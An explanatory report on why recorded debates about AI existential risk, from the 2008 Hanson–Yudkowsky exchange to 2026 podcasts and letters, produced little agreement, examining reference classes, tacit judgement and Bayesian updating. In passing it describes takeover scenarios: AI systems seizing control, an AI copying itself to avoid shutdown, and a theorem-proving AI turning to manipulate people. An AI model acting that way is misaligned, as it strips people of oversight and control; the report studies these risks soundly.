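# Why recorded debates over AI catastrophe produced so little convergence between participants

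## The recorded debates and how to measure agreement

The debate over AI catastrophe is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Since 2008, people on both sides have left an unusually full public record of their arguments in blog posts, chat logs, staged debates, podcasts and one supervised forecasting study. Almost none of the participants ended much closer to their opponents than they began, and the reasons are disputed.

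Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In this report, "the concerned" are people who think the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is high, and "the sceptics" are people who think it is low.

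The concerned fear that companies will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and that people will then be unable to stop it. In a Toronto lecture reported in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that in an AI takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots". By his account, a person who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen fighting the US military. Among the concerned, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

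Sceptics doubt one or more steps on the way there. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) quotes this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and answers that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should stop just short of human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists other points on which the camps disagree: how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every living human would stay difficult even for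 a very advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger.

Neither camp is a fringe. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording is broader than Hubinger's, which covers only extinction within the next ten years, and Christiano's takeover scenario could leave many people alive. Because the definitions differ, people who quote very different numbers can disagree less than they seem to, and they can also mean different things by the same number.

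### The main records

The oldest of the long exchanges is between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In late 2008 they argued in blog posts over how fast an AI with general intelligence could make itself more capable. A very fast rise is nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) noted that the two mostly took turns, with a couple of critical posts by other people in between. The titles of two closing posts, Hanson's "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why", hint that neither had persuaded the other.

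In late 2021 Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he co-founded, argued in chatrooms with people from other AI safety and forecasting groups. MIRI published the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Yudkowsky mainly debated how hard alignment is with Richard Ngo, and the pace of AI progress with Christiano. Christiano expected developers to scale up existing methods and AI's impact to grow gradually and predictably, while Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive by surprise and move very quickly to abilities that could save or destroy the world. Rohin Shah joined in November. All of them already worked on the problem, so their disagreement differs from the one between Alexander and Pinker.

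Two very different formats followed in 2023. One was a Munk Debate, held before a sold-out hall in Toronto as part of a Canadian series of public debates. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) contains the host's interviews with each speaker before the debate. The other was the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out where and why they differ. Its 22 participants spent eight weeks on background reading, forecasts, online discussion and video calls. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events, and the concerned participants were all experts in the field. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

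Since then much of the argument has moved to long podcasts. *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* lasts about an hour and three quarters and has opening and closing statements, much like a stage debate. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, the podcast host Liron Shapira (2026) debated one challenger at a time at a conference in Berkeley, and the audience voted on when to replace each challenger.

The other exchanges of 2026 include a panel, debates and letters. At an event held by the transhumanist group Humanity Plus, Yudkowsky faced three other veterans of the subject. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) reports that the philosopher Max More warned that too much caution does existential harm of its own, while Anders Sandberg took a middle position. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* adds that Yudkowsky's opponents favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards over his demand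 for perfect safety. In August he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, on whether people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves (researchers call this scalable oversight); *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the exchange. In September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined but answered in writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander wrote back, and Pinker replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

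| Date | Participants | Format | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2008; June 2011 | Hanson, Yudkowsky | Blog posts; one debate in person | Will AIs be able to improve themselves very quickly? | Hanson and Yudkowsky |
| Sept–Nov 2021 | Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Shah and others | Chat logs | How hard is alignment, and how suddenly will AGI arrive? | MIRI |
| April–May 2023 | 11 concerned, 11 sceptics | Eight-week supervised study | How likely is an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100? | Forecasting Research Institute |
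| 22 June 2023 | Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell | Stage debate with audience vote | Does AI research and development pose an existential threat? | Munk Debates |
| Since 2023 | For example Tegmark and Dean Ball | Long podcast debates | Should superintelligence be banned? | *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* |
| 26 Jan 2026 | Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More | Panel | Does building AI mean everyone dies? | Stellar Moments |
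| 6 June 2026 | Shapira against a series of challengers | Live podcast | Will AI probably cause extinction? | Shapira |
| Aug 2026 | Yudkowsky, Irving | 90-minute conference debate | How hard is it to align and oversee a superintelligence? | gustaf |
| Sept–Nov 2026 | Alexander, Pinker | Open letters and an essay | Are forecasts of extinction by AI credible? | Alexander; Pinker |
| 27 Nov 2026 | Erdil, Kokotajlo | Moderated podcast | Will superintelligence arrive before 2029, and what should people do? | Patel |

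### Three measures of success

Whether these exchanges failed depends on what a reader checks for.

Two opponents converge when their stated beliefs move towards each other. Measuring this requires each person's answer to the same question before and after the debate, preferably as a probability. The forecasting study collected both answers, but blog exchanges and podcasts often lack them. The result also depends on the scale used. Suppose a concerned debater goes from 50% to 40% and a sceptic from 1% to 5%. The gap shrinks from 49 points to 35, and the concerned debater accounts for 10 of those 14 points. But the sceptic's estimate is now five times what it was, which is by far the larger change when measured in odds. Audience votes measure changes in the audience's opinions rather than the debaters'. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3 percent of the Toronto audience changed their opinions,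 but this doesn't show whether LeCun or Bengio did.

Understanding is separate from agreement, and can be tested by whether each side can restate the other's case in a form the other accepts. This test is easy to fail. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years, Kokotajlo corrected him. He said he thought people would probably lose control of AI unless they substantially slowed the companies down, but he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years.

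Opponents can also agree on what divides them. To find this out, Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns stating beliefs that each suspected the other would reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Debaters who mistake a moral difference for a factual one will look for evidence that cannot resolve it.

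A crux is a question whose answer would change a participant's mind about the main dispute. Two people can disagree about a question that is not a crux for either of them. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, but would raise it to 5% if evaluators find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and lower it to 0.5% if they do not. Whether evaluators find this is a modest crux for the sceptic. (The numbers are invented, but they are consistent only if the sceptic gives the finding a one-in-nine chance, since 5% × 1/9 + 0.5% × 8/9 = 1%.) The Forecasting Research Institute used a narrower, practical version and looked for short-term indicators, usually ones that resolve by 2030, that would cause the largest expected change in each group's view. It used expected change because a finding that would shock everyone, but that almost nobody thinks will happen, is a poor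 place to look for agreement.

Different measures of agreement give different results for the conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Early on, Erdil named what he considered their biggest disagreement, the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of computing power stays fixed, but better AIs make AI research more efficient, which produces still better AIs, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and said Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Kokotajlo then argued that progress would more likely than not speed up a lot, "as Ege was describing". So they agreed on what divides them, and Erdil at least could state the argument Kokotajlo relies on. But Patel's summary of the episode puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, which is where they started. Patel also wrote that the two agreed on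 much more than he had expected, for instance that civilisation needs a plan, but nothing suggests that the conversation produced this agreement. The forecasting study had the same outcome on a larger scale, as its groups summarised each other's arguments well but hardly changed their forecasts.

Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents also find it hard to say simply whether beliefs shifted. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they had not, while about 41% said it was complicated. Some in this group said they had learned under which conditions each side's theory holds, progress that a count of changed minds would leave out.

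### What the record leaves out

People who agree seldom stage a debate. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its groups because they disagreed strongly. It points out that any single question is unlikely to bring such people much closer, since otherwise they would already disagree less. Hosts also prefer strong disagreement. After Alexander challenged Pinker, so many podcasters and debating societies offered to stage the event that Alexander apologised to Pinker for the harassment.

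Debaters have also usually heard the arguments before, and people may stop changing their minds by that point. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk in which Soares, MIRI's president, argued that superintelligence would cause extinction. Of 15 people who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimate and two lowered it. This is thin evidence, from a self-selected audience at a single event with one speaker and a moderator who raised objections. But if the pattern is general, many of the people these arguments persuade never appear in a debate transcript.

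Private changes of mind usually leave no transcript. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is an exception. It records a 2013 meeting between MIRI's leaders and several of its critics, among them Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky opened by admitting that he and the other critics often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy, then added, "But I don't really know what you guys are doing or why." People make such admissions more readily in a small meeting than on a stage.

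Yudkowsky appears in four of the ten rows of the table, so some apparent patterns in AI debates may be due to him or to the kind of opponent he attracts.

All this probably makes the record a poor guide to how often arguments about AI change anyone's mind. It is a better guide to the narrower puzzle of why committed opponents who did sit down together moved so little. Participants and observers have offered six explanations:

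- The sides compared AI with different things, so that someone who started from the slow pace of most past change arrived at a low number, and someone who started from the arrival of a more intelligent species arrived at a high one.
- The decisive reasons were tacit judgements, beliefs whose holders could not fully state their reasons, and so the arguments they did state were never the ones that mattered.
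- Each side thought that the other carried the burden of proof, the duty to supply the argument, and counted a draw as a win.
- The sides meant different things by the same words, and part of the quarrel was a verbal dispute that would disappear once both explained what they meant.
- Conceding in public costs a debater too much in reputation and standing, whatever that person thinks in private.
- So little movement is normal between committed opponents on any hard subject, and AI needs no explanation of its own.

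## The view that the sides compared AI with different things

Forecasters who take what they call the outside view predict from how similar cases turned out. They call the share of past cases that turned out a certain way the base rate. A family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take can ask how long other people's kitchens took, and ignore every reason why this one should go faster. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as the kitchen, the builder and the list of jobs. The outside view often does better, because people who plan in detail tend to be optimistic and rarely foresee what will go wrong.

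Counting requires a reference class, the set of past cases to compare the new one to, and every event belongs to many such sets. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a fifty-year-old man dies within ten years. The death rate is higher for smokers than for all fifty-year-old men and lower for marathon runners, and the insurer has hardly any data on marathon runners who smoke. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, and no rule determines how narrow the class should be.

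Choosing a comparison class is especially hard for AI because nobody has built a superintelligence, so the best-fitting class is empty. Looser classes include new technologies, jumps in economic growth and the arrival of cleverer species. They contain anywhere from one case to thousands, and estimates based on them range from a negligible risk to a very large one. If each debater started from a different class and took it for granted, arguments about the details would have had little effect. The two long exchanges about how quickly AI will improve are the best place to check this, because the participants argued openly about which comparisons were fair.

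### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact and risk. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

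Hanson took his comparisons from the history of growth. He counted perhaps four occasions on which a much faster kind of growth had begun: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern continued, another jump was due within a century or so, after which the economy would double every week to every month. But he thought that useful innovations in farming and industry had leaked to other people, who copied them, and that this had limited the lead of whoever had them first. He expected the same of AI.

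Hanson also cited a failure. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought this was about as good a chance as anyone had ever had to pull away from the rest of the world through self-improvement, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

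Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He accepted the outside view for problems with similar causes, but thought it failed when the causes changed. In those cases he recommended a "weak inside view", which means working out what drives the process and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side. He compared self-improving AI instead with the first molecule that copied itself, the arrival of human intelligence, and the nuclear chain reaction.

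Yudkowsky's clearest example was the nuclear chain reaction. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite into a pile. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which split k more atoms on average. The reaction keeps growing if k is above 1 and levels off if k is below 1. In the first self-sustaining run k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. In a nearly identical pile with a k of 0.9994, the reaction would have leveled off. Yudkowsky suggested asking, in the same way, how many further improvements each improvement to an AI triggers. He admitted that the analogy was inexact, since an AI cannot keep applying the same improvement and has to invent a new one each time.

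Their argument about chimpanzees shows how the comparisons stood up to challenge. Humans gained nearly all the benefit of trading ideas, after only a few million years of evolving separately from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary dialogue, set before humans had achieved much, in which a sceptic fails to foresee this. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with the human line and so will be 95% as good at trading ideas.

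Hanson replied that chimpanzees missed out because useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. The better brain could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, inventions also travel by imitation and conversation, so whoever has one first gains less from it. He asked what barrier would stop inventions from continuing to spread this way.

Yudkowsky answered that the important innovations would be changes to the AI's own mind. A human can't simply acquire an improved cortical algorithm or faster neurons. He later added that the AI programs of the time shared almost no learned content with each other, because their designers had built them so differently. Even if AIs did trade improvements, he thought humans would be like a country that cannot adopt any of the new technologies.

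Hanson still wanted to know why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others. In early December he said he expected growth to speed up worldwide, rather than in one place, unless the new barriers to sharing were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than the ones in farming and industry. This was progress, because the two had begun with rival analogies and ended up with a question about causes: how easily will improvements to one AI pass to others? In 2008 neither had much evidence about it.

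On other points they looked at the same history, and each thought it fit his view. Yudkowsky held that the rare innovations that change the process of invention itself, such as sex in evolution or writing and science in human history, matter more than ordinary inventions. Hanson inferred that the biggest jumps in growth should then coincide with such innovations. He thought the theory failed this test, because the arrival of humans, farming and industry had produced jumps of similar size and it seemed implausible to him that writing had caused farming. Yudkowsky replied that he had not even thought of farming as a major innovation. He then fit it into his theory by arguing that farming produced surpluses, surpluses supported specialists, and trade led to debt records and so to writing. He also thought the test measured the wrong thing. If wolves evolve to hunt better but burn more energy,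 the same land may support fewer of them, so a count of wolves can miss the improvement.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

By 2021 Christiano was the main defender of gradual progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out Christiano's forecast. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth would be far faster than it is now, but governments and researchers would have a few years of obvious warning. He gave a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

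He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. That one will already be worth a great deal, so people will have put it to use before the more powerful one exists. Chess engines, ships and computers improved in small steps like this, and British economic output follows a fairly smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

In the chat log of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay before the two talked directly. He granted that every invention has precursors but denied that 95% of a design produces close to 95% of its effect. He argued that the Wright brothers had no prototypes that flew only a bit more slowly than the Flyer, that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year earlier, and that chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's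 machinery, have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could make an animal enormously better at both. Companies, he argued, will be trying to make AI useful from the start and will find any such easy gain early. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years before it hires a sales department. Its sales then leap overnight, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything.

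Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the shape of the curve somewhat, but replied that the human case still shows what is possible. A modest number of genetic changes, selected for chipping flint and outwitting rivals, were also enough for nuclear physics, so designs exist in which a small step yields a huge range of abilities. He thought Christiano had simply assumed an answer to the further question of whether AI developers would find such a design before or after their weaker systems had transformed the economy. He also complained that the essay excluded every sudden case from the reference class but included competitive manufacturing industries.

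Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee case should not carry much weight. That seems right about timing, because a single example from a very different process is weak evidence of how many years will separate one AI from the next. But the case does refute the claim that similar designs always have similar effects, and Yudkowsky mostly used it to do that.

The two also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players sooner than most people expected. Yudkowsky thought it had broken the trend with very little new technology. Christiano thought it showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AGI was near, leaving no neglected field in which to "pull an AlphaGo". Yudkowsky replied that the world was already spending billions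 on better software when AlphaGo appeared, just not on that kind of software. AlphaGo came from a neglected field if it is compared with other Go programs, but from the edge of a rich and crowded industry if it is compared with software in general. Yudkowsky expects dangerous AI to come from the edge of such an industry too.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpreted Codex, the coding assistant OpenAI released that year, differently. Yudkowsky saw it as a product that had "suddenly popped into existence" at a high level, while Christiano saw it as one more step in a series of models that improved smoothly with size, and as a first version that was still close to useless.

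Astral Codex Ten reports a similar argument among readers over GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing model of 2020. One commenter, Matthew Barnett, showed that it continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. Another, Gwern, replied that nobody could have known beforehand which score on that test would bring which practical abilities. Both were right, because a model's score can follow a steady trend while its practical effects jump. If an AI's intelligence triples every year, for example, the step from a score of 5 to 15 might produce an obscure journal article, and the step from 66 to 200 might transform society.

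### Why shared evidence can leave the gap in place

Some arithmetic shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and a concerned opponent puts it at 20%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the sceptic's odds are 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012, and the opponent's are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The opponent's odds are about 208 times the sceptic's.

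Now both learn something they agree is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, each multiplies their odds by four. The sceptic's odds rise to about 0.0048, a probability of 0.48%, and the opponent's rise to 1, a probability of 50%. Since both multiplied by the same number, the opponent's odds are still 208 times the sceptic's. The table continues the calculation for more pieces of evidence, each equally strong and independent of the others.

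| Shared pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 208 |
| 1 | 0.48% | 50% | 49.5 | 208 |
| 4 | 23.5% | 98.5% | 74.9 | 208 |
| 10 | 99.92% | 99.9996% | under 0.1 | 208 |

Two people can therefore reason perfectly, agree about every piece of evidence and still move further apart in percentage points. It takes four pieces to bring the sceptic to roughly where the opponent began. With ten they agree for all practical purposes, so the starting point does wash out eventually, but a few evenings of argument seldom supply ten independent and agreed pieces of strong evidence. (Reassuring evidence works the other way. One piece that is four times likelier if no catastrophe is coming takes the pair to about 0.03% and 5.9%, and the gap in points shrinks at once.)

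The arithmetic makes convergence look easier than it was in the recorded debates, because it assumes that the debaters agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, disagreed about AlphaGo. Suppose one person thinks an event is twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe, and the other thinks it is equally likely either way. If the concerned person updates, the ratio between their odds rises from 208 to 416. Using different reference classes can cause this kind of disagreement, because a reference class supplies expectations about what ordinary progress looks like as well as a starting number.

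For many events, the two theories also made nearly the same prediction. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful. Yudkowsky's theory allowed for that too, until some system crossed a threshold and the world ended. Several more years of steady improvement would therefore be about equally likely under either theory and should change neither man's mind. In their logged conversation, the two spent hours looking for a forecast on which they differed, and they needed about three more months to find one they could bet on. Each named an event that would count against his own view, but neither event was likely to happen during the conversation. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth in world output within a year, clearly because of AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from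 $100 billion to a trillion dollars in a single year.

### Which comes first, the comparison or the theory?

The most serious objection to this explanation is that nobody can choose a reference class without already having a theory about the case. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from what it does to nerves and muscles. But grouping Socrates with "other people" requires some idea of which similarities matter. He argued that, similarly, putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category already assumes most of Hanson's conclusion.

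Hanson more or less agreed. He pointed out that what a hammer resembles depends on the purpose of the comparison, since its weight matters to someone packing a toolbox and its colour to someone hanging it on a wall. He said his categories were better because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades against data on economic growth, whereas Yudkowsky had invented his own. He wanted people to show that new ideas worked on familiar problems before applying them to distant ones.

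Yudkowsky had two good replies. The first was that past data usually fit several theories. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, and one can describe this as a function of time, of money invested or of effort by researchers who think at human speed. All three descriptions fit the record, but they lead to different predictions about what happens once computers do the research. His second reply concerned a paper in which Hanson had modelled economic growth with machine workers. The model included cheaper workers but not workers who think faster than people, and Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions one could add to an old model before it no longer counted as tested. Hanson answered that simple growth models normally combine the number, training and speed of workers into one quantity. That fairly describes how economists work, but it doesn't show that the simplification is safe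 when speed changes most.

A related objection is that people can use "outside view" as a term of praise for whichever comparison they prefer. In the strict sense it means counting similar cases. Hanson's post "Outside View of the Singularity" instead extrapolated from a handful of growth transitions over hundreds of millions of years, which is much less reliable. Christiano used another method, extending a trend line. By 2021 Yudkowsky was using "outside viewing" to mock this whole style of argument. Alexander calls the result "reference class tennis", and parodies it with a player who says AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and an opponent who says it will be fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. He also notes that Yudkowsky wanted to get away from analogies but kept returning to the one with chimpanzees.

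Base rates are still useful. Hanson imagined a firm that examines many models of demand for its product and finds that it loses its million-dollar investment in some and makes billions in the others. The firm concludes that the investment is an excellent bet. But very few million-dollar investments return billions, and a founder can easily write a business plan with a plausible story of explosive growth. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so no general law forbids such growth. Both points are right, since a base rate can't rule out an exception but does indicate how much evidence someone needs before expecting one. Alexander applies the same reasoning to AI with an analogy. A traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau, with three cliffs along the way, still needs a specific reason to expect a cliff larger than any of them in the next mile.

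Yudkowsky identified a weakness in this discipline, though, when he asked how Hanson would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough experience to do a decent job. A forecaster who requires precedents will do well in most years but miss the rare event without one. A fair assessment of this approach would also have to count the unprecedented events that people predicted but that never happened, and neither man attempted such a count.

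The different comparisons explain why the disagreement lasted more convincingly than they explain where it came from. Hanson compared AI with farming because he thought improvements would spread to others, and Yudkowsky compared it with the split between humans and chimpanzees because he thought they wouldn't, so citing their comparisons as the source of the disagreement mostly restates it. Considering the other's cases would have changed little, since each man would have explained them in his own terms, as Yudkowsky did with farming. But the comparisons gave them starting points that were very far apart and determined how they interpreted each new event.

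If that is correct, people who hadn't settled on a comparison should have moved more than the debaters, and there is some sign that they did. After the 2021 exchange, users of the forecasting site Metaculus lowered their probability of Christiano's four-year doubling by about 4%, to 69%. In a simple survey of readers, the median went from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky). But readers had no reputation at stake and had heard fewer of the arguments before, so these shifts don't show that reference classes were the reason.

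The explanation also covers less of the dispute than it seems to. Both exchanges were mainly about how suddenly AI would improve, which is a separate question from the chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky was willing to imagine fairly simple AI doubling the world economy over four years, as Christiano predicted, with real AGI arriving afterwards, but he said everyone would still die. Christiano could therefore have won the argument about speed without changing Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

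## The view that the decisive reasons could not be put into words

Yudkowsky's pessimism also rested on his belief that aligning a powerful AI was extremely difficult. He debated this in writing with Richard Ngo in September 2021, for several hours on each of two days, with Nate Soares as moderator. Yudkowsky kept coming back to an idea he did not know how to get across. If an opponent cannot convey their reasons, refuting the arguments they do state will change little.

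The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such understanding tacit, and observed that people can know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it. A tacit judgement may well be correct, but a listener can't check the reasons behind it, so they have to decide how far to trust the person who makes it.

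### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected AIs to eventually do most of the alignment research. He thought developers might build an AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky expected that after the first AGI, the world would have between three months and two years before too many groups could build an AI that kills everyone. He thought somebody would have to prevent this by using an AGI to carry out what he calls a "pivotal act". He doubted that anyone would soon build an AI capable of such an act but not of taking over the world.

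Yudkowsky explained why with a comparison. Suppose engineers train a system to drive red cars and never show it a blue one. It will still be able to drive blue cars, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. The engineers might teach it to refuse blue cars, but ordinary training won't produce an excellent driver of red cars that can't drive blue ones. He thought designing new technology, doing alignment research and taking over the world also have a lot in common, because in each case the AI searches through possible actions for ones that lead to a particular result, and finds ways around obstacles. He calls this "consequentialism", a word philosophers use for a theory of ethics.

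Yudkowsky drew much of his evidence from the human brain, making the same point about flint tools and nuclear physics that he made against Christiano. He also saw hints in AI. Hanson had expected developers to train AI separately for many areas, but GPT-3 generalised even more widely than Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that AI would. Yudkowsky would have liked to predict that a language model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still fail to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle, but Codex had shown that the two skills are closely related.

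The comparison explains what Yudkowsky believes but gives little reason to agree. A car's color clearly makes no difference to driving it, but the dispute is over whether proving theorems and seizing power are as similar as driving red cars and driving blue ones. The evidence from brains and language models shows that skills that look separate can rest on the same foundations, but it doesn't show how widely this holds. Yudkowsky agreed that some programs already beat people at difficult tasks without being general enough to even try to take over the world.

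### An AI that only proves theorems

Ngo answered by imagining an AI that learns to prove theorems, perhaps by solving problems that a second AI sets. He thought it could far surpass human mathematicians without having any goals in the outside world. People seek power, he argued, largely because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and lived in groups that rewarded seeking it. Genes also pass on very little of what parents know, so evolution favoured brains that can learn almost anything. An AI that practises mathematics has no such history. GPT-3 seemed to support Ngo's view, since it could reason a little but did not pursue goals for long. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed practice in complex simulated worlds before they could reason.

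Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He thought a system might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns and searching deeply. If a computer-checked proof could somehow save the world, he said, he would switch to that line of research at once. But he knew of no such proof, and he did not accept that alignment research is much like proving theorems. An AI that does science has to model the real world in order to form hypotheses about it. It may also have to design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences.

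Ngo replied that these things come in degrees. An AI that analyses particle collider data needs far less involvement with the world than a chief executive, and one trained only on tasks lasting a few hours might lose track of what it is doing after a week. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would be less dangerous if it only analysed data it had no part in producing, but he saw no way to save the world with such an AI. Ngo had no specific proposal either.

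By this point they had put much of the disagreement into words. They disagreed less about whether a narrow AI could be both brilliant and harmless than about whether such an AI could do anything drastic enough to matter.

### An argument from ignorance

Yudkowsky also had an argument for people who do not see what these tasks have in common. He said that someone who doesn't know how humans prove theorems will imagine that this ability is more separate from other abilities than it is. If they learned the details, they would find it more plausible that a theorem prover could also learn to manipulate people. Since people can work out that their ignorance biases them this way, he argued, they should correct for it even before they learn the details.

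This argument is partly sound, because a consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold after learning more, weighted by likelihood. Suppose (with invented numbers) that Ngo sees a 20% chance that a superhuman theorem prover could easily turn to manipulating people. If he is certain that the details would raise his estimate to 60%, he should say 60% today. If he thinks they are equally likely to raise it to 60% or lower it to 10%, he should say 35%. How much he should change his estimate therefore depends on how far he trusts Yudkowsky's account of what he would learn, and Yudkowsky couldn't show him the details.

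Ngo replied that ignorance also causes the opposite error, since people who don't know how different human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking creature can both see and hear. That concession weakens his argument a lot, because if ignorance can bias an estimate in either direction, a person needs to know which error is larger. Judging that requires some of the knowledge the argument was supposed to replace.

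Yudkowsky returned to the point in a later conversation with Ngo, saying that learning almost anything specific about how AGI works would make people trust comparisons with human biology less when estimating how much computing power it needs. He hoped to show that such shifts were predictable even when he could not give the specifics. As a counterexample, Ngo said he had once found the argument that AI would leap ahead because humans had fairly convincing, but found it less so after looking into how humans did it.

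In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo agrees with Christiano that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, and adds that this was because they had no culture that accumulates knowledge. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so later systems cannot make a large gain by acquiring it.

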